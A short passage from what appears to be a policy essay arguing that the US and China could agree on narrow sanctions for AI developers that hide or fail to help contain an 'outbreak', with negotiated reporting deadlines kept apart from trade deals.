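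A narrower threat would do less harm to the talks. Governments could reserve sanctions for developers that hide an outbreak or refuse to help stop it, and impose comparable penalties on their own companies under domestic law. China also has to protect its hospitals and banks from American agents, so it might see some benefit in such a rule. The two governments could negotiate the reporting deadline and emergency contacts.

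They would also have to keep the rule out of trade negotiations. If Washington would drop an outbreak listing in return for rare earths, a Chinese developer might keep quiet and wait for the next trade deal.
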